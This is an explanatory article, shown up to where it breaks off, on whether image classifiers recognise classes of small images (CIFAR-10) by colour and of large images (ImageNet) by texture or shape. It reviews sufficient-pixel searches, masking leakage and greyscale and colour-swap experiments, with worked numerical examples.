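# Do image classifiers learn their classes as colour patterns or as textures?

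## Colour, texture and shape as class features, and the two hypotheses

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog", and picks the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures, and the people who train them do not specify which properties of a picture should count. A network that recognises ships may have learned the outline of a hull, the ripple pattern of water, or just that photographs of ships contain a lot of blue. Any of these can lead to the right answer on ordinary photographs, so you cannot tell from a network's accuracy which of them it has learned.

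One hypothesis is that networks learn the classes of small images as simple colour patterns and the classes of large images as textures. The main alternative, for both small and large images, is the older view that networks learn shapes.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of learned weights, called kernels, across the image. A 3×3 kernel has 27 weights, nine for each colour. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid that shows where the kernel's pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own kernels over these grids. After many layers, a single number can depend on a large part of the image. ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN used in many experiments on this question,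 then averages each of its final grids over all positions. It computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of these averages.

A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16×16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others, so distant parts of the picture can affect one another from the first layer. A weighted sum again produces the class scores.

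The debate mostly concerns two data sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32×32×3 = 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them narrow, such as "tabby cat" and "Siamese cat". Networks usually receive these photographs at 224×224 pixels, or 224×224×3 = 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as for a CIFAR-10 image.

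### What counts as colour, texture or shape

A class feature is a property of the image that raises a classifier's score for one class across many images. (Some researchers call this a cue, and keep the word "feature" for what the network has learned internally.) It need not be a property that a person would associate with the class. For example, *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024) tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on pictures of nothing but texture, in 47 categories, and measured what share of each category the network assigned to each of the 1,000 object classes. The network strongly tended to classify dotted and polka-dotted pictures as "bib", presumably because many of the bibs in the training photographs had dots on them.

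Texture is local structure that repeats across a surface and can be described by statistics that don't depend on position in the image. This definition goes back to work on texture synthesis, and Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) adopt it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* as "spatially stationary statistics". Fur, gravel and elephant skin are obvious examples. Less obviously, a picture full of bottles also counts as a texture because its statistics are roughly the same everywhere, even though a single bottle is an object with a shape.

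Global shape is the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts, while local shape is the form of a part, such as an ear or a wheel rim. The bottles show that the border between local shape and texture is blurry, since a texture may consist of many small shapes. The computational neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte described texture as "shape at a fine scale" in the Quanta Magazine article *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. An experimenter who contrasts texture only with global shape, and finds that networks do not use global shape, cannot tell whether the networks recognised a dog by its fur or by its ears.

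Papers disagree on whether colour is part of texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines colour as chromatic information that does not depend on layout or texture, and treats it as a separate feature. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) counts colour as part of texture. A flat blue field has spatially stationary statistics, but it is not a texture under the definition above because it has no local structure to repeat. A photograph of elephant skin has both a texture and a grey colour, so a network that classifies it as "elephant" may be responding to either.

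People use the phrase "single-colour pattern" for the supposed class features of small images, but it has two readings. In the hue reading, it means a colour associated with a class, with at most a rough position, such as blue for ship or blue in the upper half for airplane. In the layout reading, it means an arrangement of pixels that all have the same colour. Zhao and colleagues produced patterns of this second kind by searching for a small set of pixels that made the network predict a chosen class when pasted onto images of other classes. In one variant, they took all the pasted pixels from a plain white image, so that only their positions could carry information.

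Simple tests can show whether the network has learned a hue, such as blue, or a spatial arrangement. Converting a ship photograph to greyscale removes hue but keeps brightness, so the ship score should fall if the network learned blue and hardly change if it learned an arrangement. Filling the whole image with blue should raise the score only if the network learned the hue, and a red ship-shaped figure should raise it only if the network learned the arrangement. Shuffling the pixels at random destroys every arrangement but leaves the amount of each colour unchanged.

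The layout reading also fits poorly with the hypothesis it is meant to express, because a figure in one colour is usually a silhouette, which is a shape. Zhao and colleagues drew that conclusion from their own patterns, which they describe as abstract shapes with some texture. Research on redrawing images in a handful of colours suggests something similar. With so few colours, an image has to convey its content largely through the arrangement of flat regions. The redrawn images in *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors and Beyond* (2022) indicate that classifiers use outlines, such as a boat's hull or a cat's body, together with details such as tabby markings and tyres. If the layout reading were right, the small-image half of the hypothesis would be mostly a version of the shape account. The hue reading is distinct from the shape account, so "the colour claim" below means the hue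 reading unless the text says otherwise.

### What shrinking does to an image

The size of an image matters because shrinking it can erase texture. For example, suppose a 224×224 picture of a striped surface alternates four columns of light pixels (brightness 210) with three columns of black ones (brightness 0), so that the pattern repeats every 7 pixels. The picture can be shrunk to 32×32 by replacing each 7×7 block with its average. Every block spans exactly one period, so it contains 28 light pixels and 21 black ones, and its average is 28 × 210 / 49 = 120. All 1,024 pixels of the small picture therefore have the value 120, which makes it a uniform grey.

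If the light stripes are instead orange, with red, green and blue values of 210, 140 and 35, the small picture becomes a uniform brown (120, 80, 20), which is exactly the average colour of the large one. The small picture therefore preserves the average colour, but no network can recover the texture from it.

Shrinking an image sevenfold by averaging 7-by-7 pixel blocks removes smoothly varying stripes that repeat every 7 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 28 pixels keep about 90% of their contrast and now repeat every 4 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep about 37% of their contrast, but they reappear with the wrong spacing. Shrinking therefore removes fine textures, distorts some intermediate ones and preserves coarse ones.

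Shrinking an image also changes the balance between surface and outline. According to Quanta Magazine's article, one reason networks might favour texture is that far more pixels carry information about an object's surface than about its boundary. For a square object 150 pixels wide, the ratio of all its pixels to those on its edge is about 38 to 1 (22,500 to 596). After a sevenfold reduction, the object is about 21 pixels wide and the ratio is 5.5 to 1. This complicates the colour claim, because the loss of fine texture favours coarse shape as well as colour. For example, a zebra may lose its stripes at 32×32 pixels while its four legs remain visible.

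Before the current debate, Fergus and Torralba wrote in a short workshop abstract, *Object recognition in small images*, that 32×32 images lack the textural cues on which many recognition algorithms of the time depended. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman then tested how much resolution people need in *80 million tiny images*, which describes the collection CIFAR-10 comes from. Participants sorted pictures into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchen, coast and highway. They needed about 64×64 pixels when the pictures were grey but only 32×32 when they were in colour, and at 32×32 in colour they did 7% worse than at full resolution. Colour can evidently make up for missing detail in human vision, at least for scenes, but the experiment did not test whether it does so for a network that classifies objects.

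There is also some evidence from networks, though it comes from unusual images. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, split test images into components that vary slowly across the picture (low frequencies) and components that vary quickly (high frequencies), then removed one component at a time and recorded the loss of accuracy. In the transform they used, the lowest component is the average red, green and blue of the whole image. When they removed it from photographs of ground surfaces, the loss was 28% at 224×224 pixels, 41% at 112×112 and 47% at 56×56. On microscope images of tissue, the loss rose from 24% to 33% and then 35%. These networks therefore depended more on average colour and brightness as the images got smaller.

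That result fits the hypothesis. In the same study, however, the losses on CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller still, were spread more evenly over a range of components. The network got most of its accuracy from low frequencies but relied less on the very lowest. Şirin and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a shape-driven data set. Low frequencies carry the rough outline of an object as well as its colour, so a preference for them doesn't show whether a network relies on shape or colour.

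### The claims and where they come from

It is best to treat the hypothesis as separate claims, because they can be true or false independently of one another.

The claim that the class features of large images are mainly textures comes from Geirhos and colleagues. They called it the "texture hypothesis" and contrasted it with the "shape hypothesis", according to which a network combines edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and parts into whole objects. In their version, textures matter more than *global* shapes for recognition by CNNs. It does not cover local shape or compare the importance of texture and colour. When they gave ImageNet-trained networks images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, the networks mostly classified them by texture. Burgert and colleagues have since disputed Geirhos and colleagues' interpretation, and argue that CNNs depend mainly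 on local shape.

The colour claim is that the class features of small images are mainly colours. It seems to have no standard source, so it is fairer to call it a conjecture. The nearest earlier version is a remark about human classification in Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). Karpathy sorted 400 CIFAR-10 images by eye and got about 94% of them right. He sometimes recognised an image by a distinct part, such as a cat's ears, and at other times purely by context and overall cues like the colours. He also guessed that the best algorithm of the day narrowed the choice to two or three classes, as if by squinting at the image, and then decided from an informative patch, perhaps of fur or a pointy ear. His account therefore gives texture and local shape a substantial role alongside colour.

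The number of pixels may not be what *causes* the difference, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in much besides resolution. CIFAR-10's ten broad classes are easier to tell apart by colour than ImageNet's thousand narrow ones, which include many kinds of brown dog. ImageNet also has more than twenty times as many training images. The training recipes differ too. The usual ImageNet recipe crops a random region of each photograph and enlarges it, which often removes part of the outline, while the usual CIFAR-10 recipe typically shifts the image by a few pixels. Zhao and colleagues come close to suggesting that resolution is the cause when they describe the texture finding, in passing, as one about networks trained on "high resolution images like ImageNet".

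This last difference is a serious rival to resolution as an explanation. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that models trained with less aggressive cropping and with colour distortion, noise and blur classified ambiguous images by shape most of the time. These changes had a much larger effect than the choice of architecture. The colour claim and the texture claim could therefore both be true of their data sets even if resolution played no part.

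### Sufficiency, reliance and preference

Saying that a network "uses" colour can mean at least three things, and experiments often measure different ones. Sufficiency means that a feature alone is enough for the model to output the class. Reliance is how much accuracy the model loses when the feature is removed. Preference is which feature determines the model's output when two features indicate different classes.

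An invented classifier shows how far these can differ. It tells ships from frogs, with equal numbers of each, by adding up points for each class. Colour is always present and always right, and it adds 1 point to the class it suggests. Shape is also always right and adds 3 points, but in 20% of the photographs something hides the object's outline and shape adds nothing. The classifier picks the class with more points and guesses when there is a tie. It makes no mistakes on ordinary photographs.

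With shape removed from every photograph, the classifier still reaches 100% accuracy from colour alone, so colour is fully sufficient. With colour removed instead, it correctly labels the 80% of photographs that have a visible outline and guesses on the rest, for a total accuracy of 90%. Its reliance on colour is therefore 10 percentage points. When a clearly visible frog appears in the colours of a ship, the classifier always labels it a frog, because shape outscores colour by 3 points to 1. Its preference for colour is therefore zero.

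The invented classifier always prefers shape to colour, yet it performs just as well when shape is removed. Burgert and colleagues point out that a real network, too, may follow a feature when features conflict because that feature is salient, not because the network needs it to classify natural images. A researcher would call the invented classifier shape-based after testing only its preference, or colour-based after testing only its reliance.

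Some experiments test more than one of these measures. Carter, Jain and colleagues came close to testing sufficiency alone when they masked 95% of each CIFAR-10 image and found that networks still made confident predictions. The patterns that Zhao and colleagues pasted into images had to overcome whatever the host image showed, so they tested both sufficiency and preference.

The table sets out what the colour claim, in both readings, and the texture claim predict for each measure.

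| Claim | Sufficiency | Reliance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour on small images, hue reading | Patches of colour without a recognisable object give the class well above the 10% that guessing achieves | Greyscale conversion costs a lot of accuracy | A frog in ship colours comes out as "ship" |
| Colour on small images, layout reading | A figure in any single colour gives the class | Greyscale conversion costs little; rearranging the pixels costs a lot | A ship-shaped figure in frog colours comes out as "ship" |
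| Texture on large images | A piece of surface without an outline gives the class | Smoothing the surfaces costs more than breaking up the shapes | A cat's outline filled with elephant skin comes out as "elephant" |

Sufficiency is the weakest of these tests, since several features can each be sufficient in the same network. The invented classifier reaches 100% with colour alone and 90% with shape alone. This result shows that colour is a class feature, and hardly anyone would deny that blue is one for ships. But the colour claim is true only if colour is the main class feature.

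The resolution claim predicts that sufficiency, reliance and preference should all shift from texture towards colour when the pixel count falls and the photographs, classes, number of training images and training recipe stay the same. A shift from texture towards shape would mean that resolution matters but the colour claim is wrong.

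## Searching for the pixels that are enough to produce a class

An experimenter can test sufficiency by running a computer search for a small set of pixels that makes a trained network output a chosen class. Two studies from 2021 did this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues looked for one pattern per class that works on many pictures, while Carter and colleagues searched each picture separately. Follow-up studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use ImageNet, so the 2021 studies are still the main evidence of this kind about small images such as those in CIFAR-10.

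### One pattern for a whole class

Zhao and colleagues worked with ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. To find a pattern for "ship", say, they start from a fixed picture called the canvas and learn a mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position. The mask controls how much of the canvas goes into a picture of some other class:

mixed image = mask × canvas + (1 − mask) × other image

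Where the mask is 1, the pixel comes entirely from the canvas, and where the mask is 0, the other image is unchanged. If the mask is 0.2, the canvas brightness is 250 and the other image's brightness is 100, the mixed pixel has a brightness of 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130. The same mask has to work on many different images, so the result can't depend on the details of any one of them.

The search adjusts the mask to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

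loss = −log(probability of the target class) + α × (sum of the mask values)

The first term shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to the mixed image being a ship, from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.11 at 0.9. The second is a sparsity term, which grows with the amount of canvas used and is weighted by α. Without it, the search could paste in the whole canvas, and an entire photograph of a ship would then count as a pattern. Afterwards Zhao and colleagues clip the mask, keeping only the pixels with the largest mask values. Their usual limit is 5% of the image, or about 51 of the 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 2,509 of the 50,176 on ImageNet.

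A pattern's score, called its predictive power, is the share of images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class once the pattern is added, divided by the network's ordinary accuracy on that class. If the network labels 54% of the altered images as ships and recognises 90% of real ships, the predictive power is 54 / 90 = 0.6. Patterns for some ImageNet classes score above 1 because the network recognises so few real photographs of those classes.

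| Pattern size | Pixels, CIFAR-10 | Mean predictive power, CIFAR-10 | Pixels, ImageNet | Mean predictive power, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.03 | 502 | 0.00 |
| 3% | 31 | 0.26 | 1,505 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 51 | 0.59 | 2,509 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 102 | 0.88 | 5,018 | 0.94 |

Other results in the same paper put the 5% figures at 0.61 and 0.62, so ImageNet's apparent lead at that size may mean little. Patterns covering 1% of the picture have almost no effect on either data set, but those covering 5% override the other 95% more often than not.

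Some of what the search finds may suit the quirks of one network rather than anything in photographs of ships. Other images that researchers produce by optimising against a network raise the same doubt. Zhao and colleagues compare their patterns with universal adversarial perturbations. Each of these is a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify almost any image to which someone adds it. A universal perturbation may alter every pixel, in any colour, and it usually looks like noise to a person. The class-wise search has much less freedom because it can only choose which canvas pixels to copy, but there are still more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024.

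### Patterns in white

Zhao and colleagues conclude that networks learn abstract shapes with some texture, but this conclusion depends on how the patterns look to a person. It also doesn't address colour, which is hard to judge with their method because the colours in a pattern come from the canvas. If the canvas is a photograph of a brown dog on a carpet, the search can't find blue pixels there, even if the network strongly associates blue with ships.

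They therefore tried four kinds of canvas, one of them plain white. Different canvases led to similar patterns for a class on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is roughly what we would expect if the classifier relied mostly on how the pixels are arranged, since the same arrangement should then turn up on any canvas. The ImageNet result has at least two possible explanations. The search may be picking out pieces of surface, which differ from canvas to canvas. The 2,509 pixels used on ImageNet would fill a 50×50 patch, enough to show fur or scales, whereas the 51 used on CIFAR-10 would fill only a 7×7 patch. Or many different patterns may work equally well on ImageNet, and the canvas only affects which one the search finds.

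The white canvas is most relevant to the colour claim, because on it the patterns of different classes can differ only in the positions of their pixels. The white patterns also had predictive power, although Zhao and colleagues show this only in a plot and give no numbers. This result supports reading "single-colour pattern" as a layout of pixels, and it means that hue cannot be the only feature that carries class information on CIFAR-10.

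Hue may still matter, because the 5% limit biases the search against it. A clipped pattern that small can hardly change the overall colour of a picture. If the other image has an average blue value of 90, covering 5% of it with pixels whose blue value is 200 raises the average only to 95.5. If the network has learned that a ship picture contains a large area of blue, no set of 51 pixels can imitate that, so the search has to find something else.

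"Layout" could mean either shape or texture. White pixels may trace the outline of a hull, or they may form specks whose spacing resembles feathers. Moving the whole pattern a few pixels sideways, or cutting it into tiles and shuffling them, would help to tell these apart, since texture should survive both changes and an outline should survive only the move.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the patterns from epoch 3 to epoch 100 of training (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The patterns changed, which is some evidence that the network's class features change as it learns. But the search could easily have missed an early dependence on hue, because it can use only the colours on its canvas. Networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations produced patterns with simpler shapes than ordinary networks did.

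Zhao and colleagues did not do this, but the same method could separate hue from layout with different canvases. For each class, one canvas would have the average colour of that class and another the average colour of a different class, at equal brightness. One would then search for the ship pattern on a ship-coloured canvas and on a frog-coloured one. The pattern on the ship-coloured canvas should have far more predictive power if the network recognises ships mainly by hue, while the two should do about equally well if it relies mainly on layout. One should also recolour the finished ship mask without a new search, which keeps the layout exactly the same. The patterns would have to cover well over 5% of the image, perhaps half, to test hue fairly.

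### Sufficient subsets of a single picture

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the fewest pixels of a given picture that keep the network's answer for that picture. Their algorithm works backwards from the full picture:

1. Mask one pixel by replacing it with the average value over all images, note the network's confidence in its original answer, and put the pixel back. Do this for every remaining pixel.
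2. Permanently mask the pixel whose absence hurt the confidence least.
3. Repeat until no pixel is left.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, the last one removed coming back first, until the confidence reaches a threshold.

The result is a sufficient input subset. Finding one for a CIFAR-10 picture takes up to 524,800 runs of the network (1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1). An ImageNet picture of 299×299 pixels would take about 4 billion. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore estimate the importance of all pixels at once from the gradient (how fast the confidence changes as each part of the mask changes) and remove 100 pixels at a time.

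Carter and colleagues found that three kinds of CNN could classify CIFAR-10 images with 99% confidence from an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or 22 to 26 pixels per image. When they kept 5% of each image and masked the rest, a network trained on full images was about as accurate as it was on full images, and slightly more confident. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, because the network classifies images confidently from pixels where people see nothing meaningful.

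To check that people can't reliably recognise the classes from so few pixels, Carter and colleagues showed four participants 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with only some of the pixels visible. With 5% visible, the participants classified 19% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They got 40% right with 30% visible and 68% with 50% visible. The researchers presume that people beat chance at 5% because of colour, since blue, for example, can suggest the sky behind an airplane or a bird.

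They also trained new networks on only the remaining pixels, and compared them with networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen pixels. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for three of the networks, with 5% of pixels kept on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

| Network | Full images | Selected pixels, no retraining | Selected pixels, after retraining | Random pixels, no retraining | Random pixels, after retraining |
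|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 10.1 | 51.3 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 0.8 | 64.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 45.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 55.7 |

Carter and colleagues conclude from the success of retraining that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals in the data and are not a product of one network's overconfidence. The next question is whether the signal lies in the pixels themselves or in the way the algorithm chose them.

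### Information in the mask

The search keeps the pixels that support the original network's answer, so their positions alone may reveal that answer, whatever their colours. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If a method masks out the object, a new network can still get the answer from the position of the mask.

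They then measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on black-and-white masks alone, without the images' pixel values. The masks came from eight methods that rank pixels by importance. The network's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. Carter and colleagues used different subsets, so this figure doesn't apply directly to their results. But their subsets have the same kind of problem, because masking with a fixed value reveals exactly where the missing pixels were.

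In Carter and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on full CIFAR-10 images, but 94.9% when trained on 5% pixel subsets selected by a ResNet18, almost matching the ResNet18 itself. A ResNet18 trained on the ResNet20's subsets fell from 95.2% to 92.5%. Accuracy depended much more on which network selected the pixels than on which was trained on them. Carter and colleagues take this as support for their view that the subsets hold valid signals whatever the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the selected pixels pass on the first network's predictions, including its mistakes.

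The high retraining figures are therefore weak evidence about colour or texture. The random pixels are more informative, because their positions don't depend on the picture and so can't leak information about it. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on 51 random pixels per image, about as many as a 7×7 image has, got between 50% and 54% right. Such a sample retains rough colours and their approximate positions, but very little fine detail. This is good evidence that coarse colour with position is enough for accuracy well above the 10% expected from guessing, as the hue reading predicts. However, the networks could also be using coarse shape, since 51 pixels can also show a dark blob on a light background. Repeating the experiment in greyscale would separate the two explanations.

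The binary masks in Rong and colleagues' experiment are in effect single-colour figures. They show that layout alone can be enough to classify CIFAR-10 images when a network is trained on it. This is a second piece of evidence for the layout reading, but it is weaker than it looks because the networks that produced the masks had seen the full colour pictures.

### Colour, texture or shape in the surviving pixels

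It is still an open question what information the *original* network, which was not trained on masked pictures, uses from the subsets. On CIFAR-10 it is unlikely to be texture, because 22 to 26 pixels leave little room for repeating local structure.

Hue is a possible explanation, but the pixel subsets transfer poorly between networks, which counts against a simple version of it. Carter and colleagues took the 5% subsets that one ResNet18 classified with 94.8% accuracy and tested other networks on them. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from different random starting values, got 25.8% right, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. If two networks have both learned to associate blue with ships, they should both classify the same blue pixels as a ship. Colour associations shared by all the networks may well explain the accuracy above the 10% expected by chance, but most of what the first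 network relied on was specific to it.

Part of that peculiarity may lie in how a network reacts to masking. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16×16 patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 shifted its predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the picture gone, its answers were largely unrelated to what was still visible. A vision transformer can leave out the masked patches, and its answers stayed sensible. In the examples in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), a ResNet-50 still misclassified partly masked pictures that transformers got right by leaving out the masked patches. The search by Carter and colleagues tries hundreds of thousands of combinations of pixels and uniform background, so it may well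 end on one where the background helps produce the class.

The outline of a uniform fill can even reveal the class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) covered the labelled object in flat black or grey. For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisk, this reduced accuracy much less than a masking method designed to hide the shape of the mask. A flat silhouette therefore carries class information on ImageNet, even though the texture claim implies that it should carry little.

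In the ImageNet subsets that Carter and colleagues found, the pixels for "pizza" lay on the rim of the plate and the table, which suggests shape. Those for "giant panda" included bamboo, which suggests texture, and those for "traffic light" were sky, which suggests colour. All three cues came largely from the object's surroundings. Across 1,000 pictures, the subsets clustered at the image borders. The algorithm may have caused some of this clustering, since its gradient version also picked the borders of CIFAR-10 images, where the exhaustive version mostly did not.

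On average, "bath towel" needed only 1.3% of the image, about as many pixels as a 34×34 patch, while "English foxhound" needed 40%. Burgert and colleagues separately list "bath towel" among the classes with unusually high reliance on texture. A small sample is plausibly enough when the class feature repeats across a surface. But "wallet" and "coffeepot" also needed less than 2%, so a small subset alone doesn't show that a class is recognised by texture.

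### Newer searches on ImageNet

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran a search of this kind on 15 ImageNet networks in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. Their tool divides a picture into four regions, masks every combination of them, and subdivides the regions that preserve the network's original classification. After many rounds from different starting divisions, it ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank image until the network outputs the original class again. ConvNeXt and EVA networks, which are large recent designs, needed 5% to 8% of the image. ResNets with 152 layers needed about 14%, and Inception networks needed 23% to 25%.

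Kelly and colleagues' figure for Inception v3 was 24%, against 9% for the same design in Carter and colleagues' study. Yet Kelly and colleagues set the easier condition, requiring only that the original class come out on top, with no minimum confidence. Carter and colleagues used only pictures that the network already classified confidently, which may account for part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the search, because removing pixels in small batches can leave a much sparser set than refining regions. Both figures are upper bounds on the true minimum that a better search could lower, and neither should be read as the amount of a picture that a network "looks at".

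The two studies also had opposite results for misclassified pictures. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, and took this as a sign that weak evidence leads to mistakes. On ImageNet, Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified pictures, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The studies used different data, algorithms and stopping rules, so it is hard to say which difference produced the reversal.

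Both studies found that networks differ in the pixels they need. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between the pixel sets of five leading networks on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), and got values between 0.14 and 0.30. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) compared a vision transformer with a ConvNeXt. Of all the pixels in either network's mask, about 13% were in both. Two searches on the same network shared about 60%, so chance in the search can't explain the difference. If all ImageNet networks recognised a class by one dominant texture on the object, one would expect more overlap, although networks could sample a texture that covers a large surface equally well in many places.

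Trędowicz and colleagues learned a soft mask much as Zhao and colleagues did, but for one picture at a time. When they kept only the top 10% of pixels, two transformers still gave the original class average probabilities of 74% and 76%. They filled the gaps with a method that Rong and colleagues devised to hide the mask. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Such precautions are still normal practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, includes the same test to guard against leakage through the shape of the removed pixels.

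The choice of fill matters for the question of colour against texture. Averaging the neighbours spreads the colours of the surviving pixels into the gaps, so the network receives a smooth colour picture as well as the 10% of original pixels. Blurring has a similar effect. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) describes a search for the smallest set of regions that keeps 90% of a ResNet-50's score while the rest of the picture is blurred. The blur removes fine texture but leaves broad colours, so pixels that are sufficient against a blurred background may be supplying only the texture or local shape that the blur removed. Trędowicz and colleagues mix a heavily distorted copy of the picture into the blurred background while searching for a mask, to discourage the search from depending on leftover colour and weak texture statistics.

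Individual examples from the newer work point to texture and local shape on large images. In *EXP-CAM* (2025), about 2% of the pixels of an otter photograph, mostly on the face and fur, were enough to keep its label. The same method traced a mistaken "paint brush" label for a wooden toilet seat to the decorative print on the seat. The search kept parts of both the otter's face, which is local shape, and its fur, which is texture, so the otter example doesn't show which of the two the network could have done without.

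### From sufficient pixels to ordinary pictures

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) formally defines a sufficient set as a minimal subset of an image's pixels that yields the original class when all other pixels are masked. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the rest of the image is visible but belongs to another class. Ordinary pictures meet neither condition.

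Pixels can be sufficient for a class without the network relying on them, a distinction that also applied to colour and shape in the invented ship-and-frog classifier. Suppose each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture adds to or subtracts from the score for "ship", and a simplified network answers "ship" whenever the total is above 10. The 51 strongest pixels add 0.2 each, or 10.2 together, which is enough for "ship". Another 600 add 0.05 each, or 30, and the remaining 373 subtract 0.05 each, or 18.65. Without the 51 strongest pixels, the total is 30 − 18.65 = 11.35, so the answer is still "ship". The search would return those 51 pixels, even though removing them, whatever colour or shape they showed, would not reduce the network's accuracy on this picture.

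Real pictures have this kind of redundancy. Kelly and colleagues show a seashell for which the pixels sufficient for a ResNet don't overlap with those sufficient for another network, and their tool can also find several separate sets for a single network. Carter and colleagues warn that a network trained on 5% subsets of the pixels may use different features from one trained on full images. Their results support this. Their ResNet18 trained on the subsets, without the usual random crops and flips, classified full CIFAR-10 pictures with only 21% accuracy. Measuring how much a network relies on colour or texture requires whole pictures with only that feature removed.

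## Removing or changing colour in small and large images

Colour is easier to remove from a whole picture than texture or shape, because turning a pixel grey doesn't move it. If the colour claim is right, networks trained on small images should lose much of their accuracy without colour, and more than networks trained on large images.

### Ways of changing the colours

Greyscale conversion replaces the three numbers of each pixel with a single brightness. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, used a standard formula and copied the result into all three channels, so that the network could take it as input:

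brightness = 0.29 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Converting an image to greyscale keeps the pattern of light and dark, and so most of the texture and shape, but it can erase an outline. A red hull with the values (200, 40, 25) and a blue sea with the values (30, 90, 200) both have a brightness of about 85, so the hull is almost indistinguishable from the water in greyscale. Some of the accuracy that a network loses on greyscale images may therefore come from the loss of shapes that were visible only by their colour.

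Singh and colleagues also swapped the channels, moving green values into the red channel, blue into green and red into blue. The sea turns green (90, 200, 30) and the hull blue (40, 25, 200). The swap keeps the outline and makes the hues wrong, but it also changes the pattern of light and dark, since the sea now has a brightness of 147 and the hull 49. White, grey and black pixels don't change because their three values are equal. The swap moves every other hue by exactly a third of the colour wheel, while other experiments rotate the hues by a range of angles.

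The idea of showing objects in unnatural colours comes from psychology. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which the right colour helped people to recognise natural things such as fruit, but made little difference for manufactured things such as airplanes. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) reported an early example with a network in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. They changed the hue of one photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, and gave all three versions to AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012. They concluded that colour can be very important for classification. They could also reconstruct the apple's colour from the network's class probabilities alone, mostly from the small probabilities of classes it had not chosen. One photograph can't show how often colour decides the answer, but AlexNet takes large images, so colour clearly matters to some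 extent for large images too.

### Testing in greyscale and training in greyscale

Researchers can measure how much a network trained on colour images relies on colour by testing it on greyscale versions. If they want to know how much colour adds to what a network could learn from everything else in the images, they can train a new network in greyscale.

A classifier can rely on colour even when one trained without it would be just as accurate. The invented ship-and-frog classifier lost 10 percentage points without colour, because it had to guess whenever the outline was hidden. Suppose the photographs with hidden outlines also showed rippling water or frog skin, which the classifier never learned to use because colour was enough to tell the classes apart. A new classifier trained in greyscale would learn those textures and get back to 100%. Face recognition seems to be a real case of this,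 since *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) found that deeper networks trained and tested only in greyscale were about as accurate as those that used colour.

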